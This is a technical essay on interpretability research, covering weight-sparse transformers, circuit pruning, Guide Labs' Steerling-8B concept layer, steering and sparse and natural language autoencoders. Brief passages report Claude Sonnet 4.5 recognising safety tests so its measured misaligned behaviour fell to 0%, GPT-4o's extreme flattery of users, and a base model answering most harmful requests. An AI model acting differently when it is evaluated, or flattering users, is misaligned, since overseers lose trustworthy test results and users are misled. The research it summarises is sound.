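A doctor could read the asthma term in the pneumonia model because it was separate from the other terms. A neuron in an ordinary language model has no label and is connected to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe small language models that they trained at OpenAI with most of those connections missing. They wanted to find circuits (small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable task) simple enough to read connection by connection.

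### Why ordinary neurons are hard to read

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

For example, a network could use two neurons to represent three concepts as the activation pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' activations by that concept's pair and adds the results. When only the first concept is present, the scores are 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative scores gets the right answer. If all three concepts are present, the pairs add up to zero and the network can't detect any of them, but this matters little if they rarely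 occur together. The first neuron alone can't be used to tell the second concept from the third, because its activation is −0.5 for both.

The usual remedy is to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to split the trained model's activations into separate concepts. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may partly reflect the second network.

Ordinary neurons may also be less tangled than the theory suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

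### Training with most weights at zero

The OpenAI models are transformers much like GPT-2, the company's 2019 language model, and were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Each training step first adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, as usual, then keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 and could keep two weights, it would become 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. Later steps still adjust the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an adjustment moves it further from zero than one of the kept weights.

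Training usually starts with no weights forced to zero, and the limit on nonzero weights tightens over the first half. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an article for general readers, describes neurons with a few dozen connections each. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many combinations, so the limit favors models that keep each concept in one place. As with the additive model, people restrict the model's form and leave its content to training.

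### Counting the connections a task needs

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to score readability. In each, a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should follow.

The researchers then pruned the model separately for each task by deleting nodes, which are single neurons or channels (the individual numbers that a layer reads, writes or compares). They deleted a node by freezing its activation at its average over the training data, so that it carried no information about the current input. In a second round of training, they trained an on-off switch for every node, penalizing both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. This gave the smallest circuit they could find with a loss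 of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The model's score is the average number of edges in these circuits, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A lower score counts as more readable. But even a small circuit might be hard to understand, just as FunSearch's c14 baffled the people who studied it despite being only a few lines long. Gao and colleagues therefore also spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out by hand what the nodes did.

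### The quotation circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two stages.

One neuron in the first layer is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Together they encode where the string began and which kind of mark opened it.

Much later in the network, an attention head copies information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the point where the string should end. A token's "key" determines how much weight the head gives it, and its "value" is what the head copies. This head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it locates the opening mark and copies its type. The model then predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

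The circuit still did the task almost perfectly with everything else in the model frozen. Deleting the circuits and leaving the rest of the network intact made performance on the tasks collapse. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges altogether. The circuit uses 9 of these, and the other 32 serve some other purpose. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

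### Predicting a failure from the bracket circuit

A second task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In Python, [1, 2] is a flat list and [[1, 2], [3, 4]] is a nested one. The circuit has a detector for open brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model closes two brackets.

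Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly in both cases. After 40 tokens, two open brackets give 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model treats the nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model. They also predicted that stray open brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average, and these did make the model close a flat list twice. Ordinary models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

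This is the best result in the paper, because the circuit told the researchers which inputs to try.

The bracket circuit needed more manual work than the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues merged some redundant parts by hand to reach a version with 7 nodes and 4 edges. The channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task as a guide.

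They explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, only in outline. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it. A later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type.

### What the readability costs

At equal loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than an ordinary model's. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model had both better predictions and smaller circuits. Longer training also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

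The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. The H100, a widely used chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse models could not close it.

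The additive model lost no measurable accuracy on the pneumonia records, but a developer who used the extra hundredfold compute to train an ordinary language model would get a far more capable one than the model with few connections, so Sutton's argument applies fully. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same patterns in larger ordinary models.

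### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an ordinary model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", which translate between the models' activations at each layer. They trained a sparse model and its bridges together, so that a prediction could start in one model and finish in the other with little change to the output.

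In the first test, the researchers gave the ordinary model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed one channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. The second test used a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as "while True". Changing it moved the ordinary model's prediction in the right direction, but less strongly.

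These preliminary results come from two tasks and two channels chosen by hand. They show that the sparse model can be used to find a place in the ordinary model where the type of quotation mark matters. The ordinary model could still compute that type quite differently from the sparse model.

### Circuits that appear only after pruning

Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test gives the supposedly irrelevant nodes values from other inputs instead of freezing them at their averages. It also swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect performance.

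A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program later repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and found more serious problems. The main result mostly held, as sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsensical task.

The ordinary version of this task was to continue a sentence with "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. In the nonsense version, the right answers were "is" and "when". Learning that rule would not help a model predict text, yet a pruned circuit of about 30 nodes got it right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense version was only slightly harder to find.

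Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one pruned circuit, the attention head spread its weight evenly over the sentence, although in the original model it attended back to the name.

A third task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person named. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works on sentences with two men or two women. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits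 that were almost always wrong on them.

Pruning can mislead in this way because it looks for any set of nodes that gives the right answers. If it keeps one node and deletes another that normally cancels its effect, the first node can do a job in the circuit that it never did in the model.

The replication therefore suggests that a circuit can be small, accurate and readable without being faithful. The 16-fold figure comes from comparing such circuits, so it needs checking with a better pruning method. The replication is not evidence against sparse training, as its author points out. It also deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may make circuits more faithful, but in the replication it also made them much larger, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

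The bracket result holds up well against this criticism. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict how the whole model fails on long lists, which would have been unlikely if the circuit existed only after pruning.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without pruning the model. They deleted a single weight, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that finds such places. For one weight in an OpenAI model, the program checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

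To test the program, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only at the positions the program picked out. The program passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight at all the other positions instead undid at most 25%. It also had to pick out no more than half of all positions. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only weights whose programs passed reliably.

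| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model from the replication | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a model more readable, because every test measures a weight's effect in an otherwise complete model. However, the explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation, although some of them may respond to things that a short program about nearby words cannot express.

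### Cheaper ways to get a sparse model

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the smallest version of GPT-2, already trained, and replaced each of its main weight matrices with the product of two sparse ones. They then fine-tuned the remaining weights. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model with about as many nonzero weights that they had trained to be sparse from the start. Conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training text, while training the other model used 2.9 billion.

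On two of four tasks, deleting the circuits found in the sparse-trained model barely hurt its performance, so the model did not depend on them. The converted model's circuits passed this test on all four tasks. But about a third of the sparse-trained model's weights were nonzero, compared with a thousandth in OpenAI's sparsest models, so its failures are weak evidence about those models.

Removing connections from a network after training does not always simplify its computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image model made its weights more modular but not its computation.

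Developers can also limit how many neurons are active instead of how many connections the model has. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

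That model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one, a much smaller penalty than OpenAI's. But its readable parts are less complete, because each neuron can still have connections to every channel. Korznikov and colleagues found their circuits, typically of about 12 neurons, by setting all other neurons to zero, so the doubts raised by the replication apply to those circuits too.

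### Whether a capable model has a simple description

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, still defends the attempt in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* and suggests a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, as a possible goal. Gao acknowledges that random neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits.

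A commenter replied that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of that detail, and that no person can keep all of it in mind. Sutton gave almost the same reason for expecting hand-built systems to level off. A person may still be able to check one behaviour at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with brackets, but would have to know which behaviours to check.

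## A language model with a layer of named concepts

OpenAI's sparse models had few connections, but researchers still had to work out what each part meant. A concept bottleneck model avoids that step because its developers choose the meanings before training. The model first estimates concepts that people can understand, then makes its prediction from those estimates. For example, a bird classifier might estimate whether the wings are black and the beak is hooked, and use the answers to name the species. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the species, which is a serious obstacle for a model trained on a trillion words.

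The company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which it released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. Steerling starts with blank blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of each block in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. Thirty-two ordinary transformer layers turn the text into activations, and a concept layer then re-expresses the final layer's activations as a combination of concepts before the model chooses a word.

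### Labelling the training text

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. It first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model from Mistral described each passage with tags, such as "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques" for a scene from a Pokémon cartoon. Atlas sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the rest, and Atlas merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model trained on these examples then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

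Atlas needed far less human work than Cyc, but its entries contain much less information. A Cyc assertion states a fact, while an Atlas concept is a category, such as a topic or a tone, with a name and a one-sentence description.

A language model can invent a fluent name for a group of words that has no real theme, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. Participants first saw the words most typical of passages with a given concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second round, people rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. The second round covered only 34 concepts. It is still decent evidence that the naming procedure works,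 though it does not test what Steerling does with the concepts.

The labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not which words express it. Training therefore combines the concept's activations k at different positions t into one probability for the passage:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − kₜ)

If the activations are 0.6 and 0.5 at two positions and zero elsewhere, P is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training pushes P towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. The model has to learn where in the passage the concept belongs.

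### A word's score as a sum

A language model gives every possible word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In Steerling, the score of a word y is

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

The first sum covers the known concepts, which come from Atlas. kᵢ measures how active concept i is, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ · W_y measures how much that concept raises or lowers the word's score. The second sum does the same for about 101,000 "unknown" concepts, which the model forms during training to cover what the known concepts miss. The last term comes from the residual, ε, the part of the activations that neither set of concepts reproduces. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one word.

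Suppose the model is completing "Off the coast, the crew spotted a" and has two candidates for the next word, "whale" and "submarine". Two known concepts are active, marine animals at 0.8 and naval vessels at 0.5. The table shows what happens when someone turns off the marine animals concept. All the numbers are invented.

| Contribution | whale | submarine | whale, after the edit | submarine, after the edit |
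|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine animals | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Naval vessels | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Unknown concepts and residual | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Probability | 62% | 38% | 18% | 82% |

A person can calculate this effect without running the model again. Its size depends on how much of the score came from the named concept. If marine animals had supplied only 0.6 of the score for "whale" and the unnamed parts 2.4, the original prediction would have been the same, but turning the concept off would have left "whale" ahead, with a probability of 57%.

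The edit must also hold the residual fixed. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the known concepts, unknown concepts and residual always add up exactly to the original activations. If the model recalculated the residual after the edit, it would restore what the edit removed. Nothing in the layer's structure prevents information from bypassing the concepts, so the name "bottleneck" fits only loosely. Training discourages this bypass by randomly dropping the residual, at a rate of 30% in the later stages, and by teaching the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss.

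*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the layer that passed on only the sum of the concepts, with no residual. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a smaller test model trained without it did clearly worse. That model scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for a passage, compared with 36% for a model trained with the residual.

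### How much the named concepts explain

According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer accounts for 87.6% of the average prediction in Steerling's base model and 89.3% in the version trained to follow instructions. They add the sizes of the contributions from known concepts, which had names before training, and unknown concepts, which didn't, then divide by the total including the residual. The measure therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of concept. If a word gets 6 from known concepts, 2 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual, the result is 89%, and it is the same if known concepts contribute 2 and unknown ones 6.

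Madsen and colleagues give only a combined share for the known and unknown concepts, with no separate figure for the known ones. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), also gives only a combined share, of over 84%. At least a tenth of the average prediction therefore bypasses the known concepts, and it could be far more. One experiment suggests that the unknown concepts matter a good deal. In a test model, storing them in full instead of in compressed form raised the combined share from about 80% to 90%, even though the list of known concepts stayed the same.

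Steerling's unknown concepts depend on post-hoc interpretation. Training divides them into separate units, but people can name each one only afterwards, by looking at the words it favours. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for garbled characters. On the company's coherence score, unknown concepts clustered around 0.20–0.30 and known ones around 0.35–0.45.

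The announcement also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the two sets of concepts together account for most of the model's performance, but it doesn't show how much each set contributes.

### Testing whether the cost grows

The concept layer adds much less overhead than weight sparsity. It makes up about 89% of a model whose other layers have 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling, because the other layers grow faster than the concept layer as models get larger.

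To measure the concept layer's effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and models that fill in blanks as Steerling does, each with and without the layer. For each of four computing budgets, they trained models of several sizes and estimated which size would give the lowest prediction loss. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much computation cuts the loss of left-to-right models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the models that fill in blanks, the figures are 11% and 15%.

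Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. Models with concepts seem to improve faster as they grow, but the researchers attribute this to the large concept list, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. The difference in improvement should therefore fade at larger scales.

The direct comparison between models with and without concepts covers a narrower range of compute than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. Together they span a factor of about 50, and the two groups overlap across only a factor of ten. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it has no counterpart without concepts.

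The evidence at Steerling's size comes from a curve fitted to the small concept models, which predicted that Steerling would have a loss of 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72. That error is fairly small, given that Steerling used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of those models, and it would probably have been bigger if the loss added by the concept layer rose steeply with scale. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the experiment, because Guide Labs released the model without its training code.

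Four measures of readability also improved with computation in the small models. The table compares the forecasts for Steerling with its actual results.

| Measure | Forecast | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prediction through the concept layer (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favours, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
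| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Three of these measures closely follow quantities that training rewards, so it is not surprising that larger models do better on them. The match between names and words is more informative because nothing in training rewards it directly, but the Mistral model that named the concepts also graded the matches. The improvement was also uneven within Steerling's own training. The overlap rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell in the next stage, then rose during instruction training to well above its earlier level.

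### Comparison with other open models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling's base model with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the six models' average of 57.8%. It beat LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but the best model, OLMo 2 7B, reached 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

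These results show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but they can't isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data and computation. Some of Steerling's weaknesses had other causes. For much of its pretraining, for example, most of the words in each passage were blank. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 29.8%, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the blanks. Further training with fewer blanks and better data raised the score to 46.4%.

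### Whether the labels drive the decisions

One critic, in a forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objected that Guide Labs had used "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce the right signal while making its decisions another way. Steerling's training rewards it for activating concepts that match the labels, so the critic suspected that the labels might have no causal effect on what the model does.

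The paper's answer is that the contributions are part of the calculation that produces the score. Turning a concept off while holding the rest of the sum fixed changes the score by exactly that concept's contribution. This is a sound guarantee about the last step, which an ordinary probe lacks. But it doesn't establish that the concept's name is right. The arithmetic would still be exact if a unit carried information its name doesn't cover, which is called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also carries information about gender.

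To limit leakage, Steerling's developers often replaced the model's own estimates of the known concepts with the correct labels during pretraining, so that later steps couldn't rely on anything hidden in the estimates. The replacements had to be phased out eventually, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use. In a test model, phasing them out early lowered the score for how well the concepts' names matched the words they favoured from about 3.7 to 2.6. For Steerling, the developers waited until the final 150 billion tokens before instruction training, and the score held at 3.77. This is reassuring about the words each concept favours, but it doesn't show what makes the concept active.

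The larger limitation is that the sum comes after 32 ordinary layers. OpenAI's bracket circuit revealed the averaging that made a model fail on long lists, whereas a concept layer might attribute both the right and the wrong bracket to a concept such as "Python lists" without revealing the averaging. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The explanation is faithful to the final calculation, but the critic's doubt still applies to the layers before it.

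Another objection is Steerling's size. OpenMined estimates that training a current model takes about 1,300 times as much computation as Steerling used. Madsen and colleagues answer that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model, and they present Steerling as evidence that the approach is viable, not as a finished system.

Their figure assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, although they hope to reach millions. Each known concept takes about 8,200 weights at Steerling's width, so a million would need about 8 billion, as many as Steerling has in total now. Compressing the known concepts, as Guide Labs already does with the unknown ones, would reduce the number of weights, but nobody has tested whether the compressed concepts would keep their meanings.

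### Steering and suppression

Each concept has its own direction in the activations, which people can use to steer the model. Guide Labs adds this direction to the activations at a series of layers. The model then keeps computing with the altered values, so people cannot predict the full effect of the change from the exact sum.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. The Mistral model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept and how well the output read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

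| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they were steered. The model had not encountered steering in pretraining, so the developers added short training phases that taught it to respond. Steering then expressed the concept more strongly than the earlier prompting had, but the text was worse, and the combined scores were nearly equal. The main advantage of steering is that it doesn't depend on the model following a written request.

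Turning a concept down can have side effects. Simply subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. Guide Labs therefore lowers only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely, and also pushes the activations away from the concept.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the base model gave harmful responses to 80% of test requests for harmful material, such as instructions for making explosives. Turning down selected concepts and copying in the activation pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that" reduced this to 29%. The company reports that this beat fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but it fine-tuned a different model, LLaMA-8B, so the comparison is only rough. Part of the method forces a refusal, so the lower rate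 is weak evidence about whether the model still has the harmful knowledge.

Turning off a concept suppresses unwanted behaviour, though Ismail and colleagues describe it as a way to "unlearn" that behaviour. The weights don't change, and the earlier layers still compute whatever made the concept active. Anyone who runs the released model without the edit gets the behaviour back at once, so a relearning test is unnecessary. Even with the edit in place, unknown concepts or the residual may carry the same information. Permanently deleting the concept's weights would remove one route to the output but leave the routes through the unknown concepts and the residual. In the pneumonia model, by contrast, setting the asthma term to zero did remove it, because the model had no hidden layers behind its visible terms.

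Removing the behaviour at its source would mean finding the text that taught it and retraining the model without that text. Steerling can help by retrieving training passages that resemble a given output. But Madsen and colleagues stress that a passage resembling an output did not necessarily cause it, so deleting those passages might leave the behaviour intact.

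## Reading a finished model: labelled features, learned descriptions and written reasoning

Developers have to choose sparse connections or a concept layer before they train a model, and nearly all the models in use today have neither. Reading these models requires post-hoc interpretation, and Sutton's argument applies to the researchers' own labour there. The OpenAI team that traced three circuits in its sparse models spent about a day on each. At that rate, a million circuits would take one person about 4,000 working years, and larger models presumably contain more. If hand-built systems lose because people can't write down enough knowledge, handmade explanations should lose for the same reason to learned methods of explanation that improve with more computation.

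### What interpretability research should aim for

Some sceptics take Sutton's essay further and expect any improvement based on interpretability to be a specialised design that scaling will eventually overtake. Potts replies that studying a model can also lead to better general designs, and gives the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Early transformers gave each position in a text its own code. Researchers studied how the models used these codes and found schemes that helped make much longer inputs possible, which scaling up the old scheme would not have done. Potts defines interpretability broadly here, to include almost any careful study of why a model fails.

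He is less impressed by the field's record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one used analysis of the model's weights or activations to find or fix the problem.

Leo Gao of OpenAI still wants to understand networks completely. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which displays the program's whole state, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when it will stop working. But Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A commenter hopes that AI can do much of the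 work, which would answer the objection about labour.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete understanding of models as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, recommends choosing a practical task with a measurable result and trying the simplest method first. Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this from its activations during the tests. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers could do this with little understanding of how the model recognised a test.

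The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model learning from mathematical solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire breaks each update to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and reject the slang. Simply deleting the part for slang fails because the model learns the slang by another route, but the company reports that other algorithms work.

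Goodfire considers this approach consistent with Sutton's lesson because it adds computation to training without writing human rules into the model. That seems fair as long as the labelling is automatic, though someone still has to decide which lessons the model should keep. Using these tools in training also makes them less trustworthy as an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests using one set of techniques for training and another for testing, which would help only if the two sets don't miss the same problems.

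Another proposal follows Sutton most closely. Researchers would train AI assistants to interpret other models, rewarding them for predictions that can be checked, such as what a model will do after someone switches off certain neurons. The assistants would have to express what they learned in a form people can read. The two main attempts to read activations automatically, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, each have part of this design.

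### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons stored three concepts as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (0.25, 0.435) are hard to interpret by themselves, but they equal half of the first pair plus half of the second. A good autoencoder would therefore give the three concepts the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It is trained to rebuild the original activations accurately while using few features at a time.

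Real autoencoders have from about 16,000 to a million features. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms". Training produces the features without a human list of concepts, so the method seems well suited to large models. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with, so in 2025 several groups tested whether the features were useful.

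Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding from a model's activations whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard kinds of probe did best on validation data, then repeated the selection with probes based on autoencoder features added to the choices. The new probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average score on fresh data. The features gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, and they often did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

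Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new datasets and new disguises. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new data. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

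The results for steering were similar at first. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted this by showing that autoencoders came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark if a supervised procedure chose and labelled the features. This makes the features more useful for steering, but the method loses some of its appeal, which was that it needed no supervision.

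Other studies cast doubt on the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The autoencoder's features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 with full training. So a feature, like the circuits that appeared only after pruning, can have a convincing description without being part of how the model works.

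Sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed through them that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets, and a probe could have used those differences to tell them apart. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could often expose such flaws too, but a linear probe by itself only detects what someone trained it to detect.

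### Training a model to describe activations

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h (the full list of numbers at one layer for one token) and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

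‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it has to choose whole words. Suppose it writes "a rhyme about a rabbit" for one activation and "a news report" on another try, and the rebuilt activations miss by 0.2 and 0.6. Training then makes descriptions like the first more likely.

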